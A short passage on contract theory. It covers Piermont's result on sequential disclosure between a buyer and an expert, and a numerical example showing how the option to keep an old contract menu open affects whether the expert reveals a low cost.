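Piermont proves that such a process can achieve any outcome that an incentive-compatible mechanism can. To protect herself against the worst kind of expert, the buyer should choose her best contract in each round as if the expert had nothing more to reveal. This rule suits a buyer who can't guess what is still missing, because she never has to plan for it.

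Whether the expert discloses depends a great deal on what he can fall back on. The 0.99 contractor kept quiet because speaking would have replaced a contract worth 14.08 to him with one worth 0.09. If he could reject her new proposal and still choose from the old menu, he could tell her about his low cost without losing anything. She would then have to offer him slightly more than before, for example nine units for 23, which gives him 14.09 and her 26.5, compared with the 26 she gets when he keeps quiet. But she has to promise to keep the old menu open before she knows what he will tell her, because once she knows, she would rather offer him 9 for the nine units.
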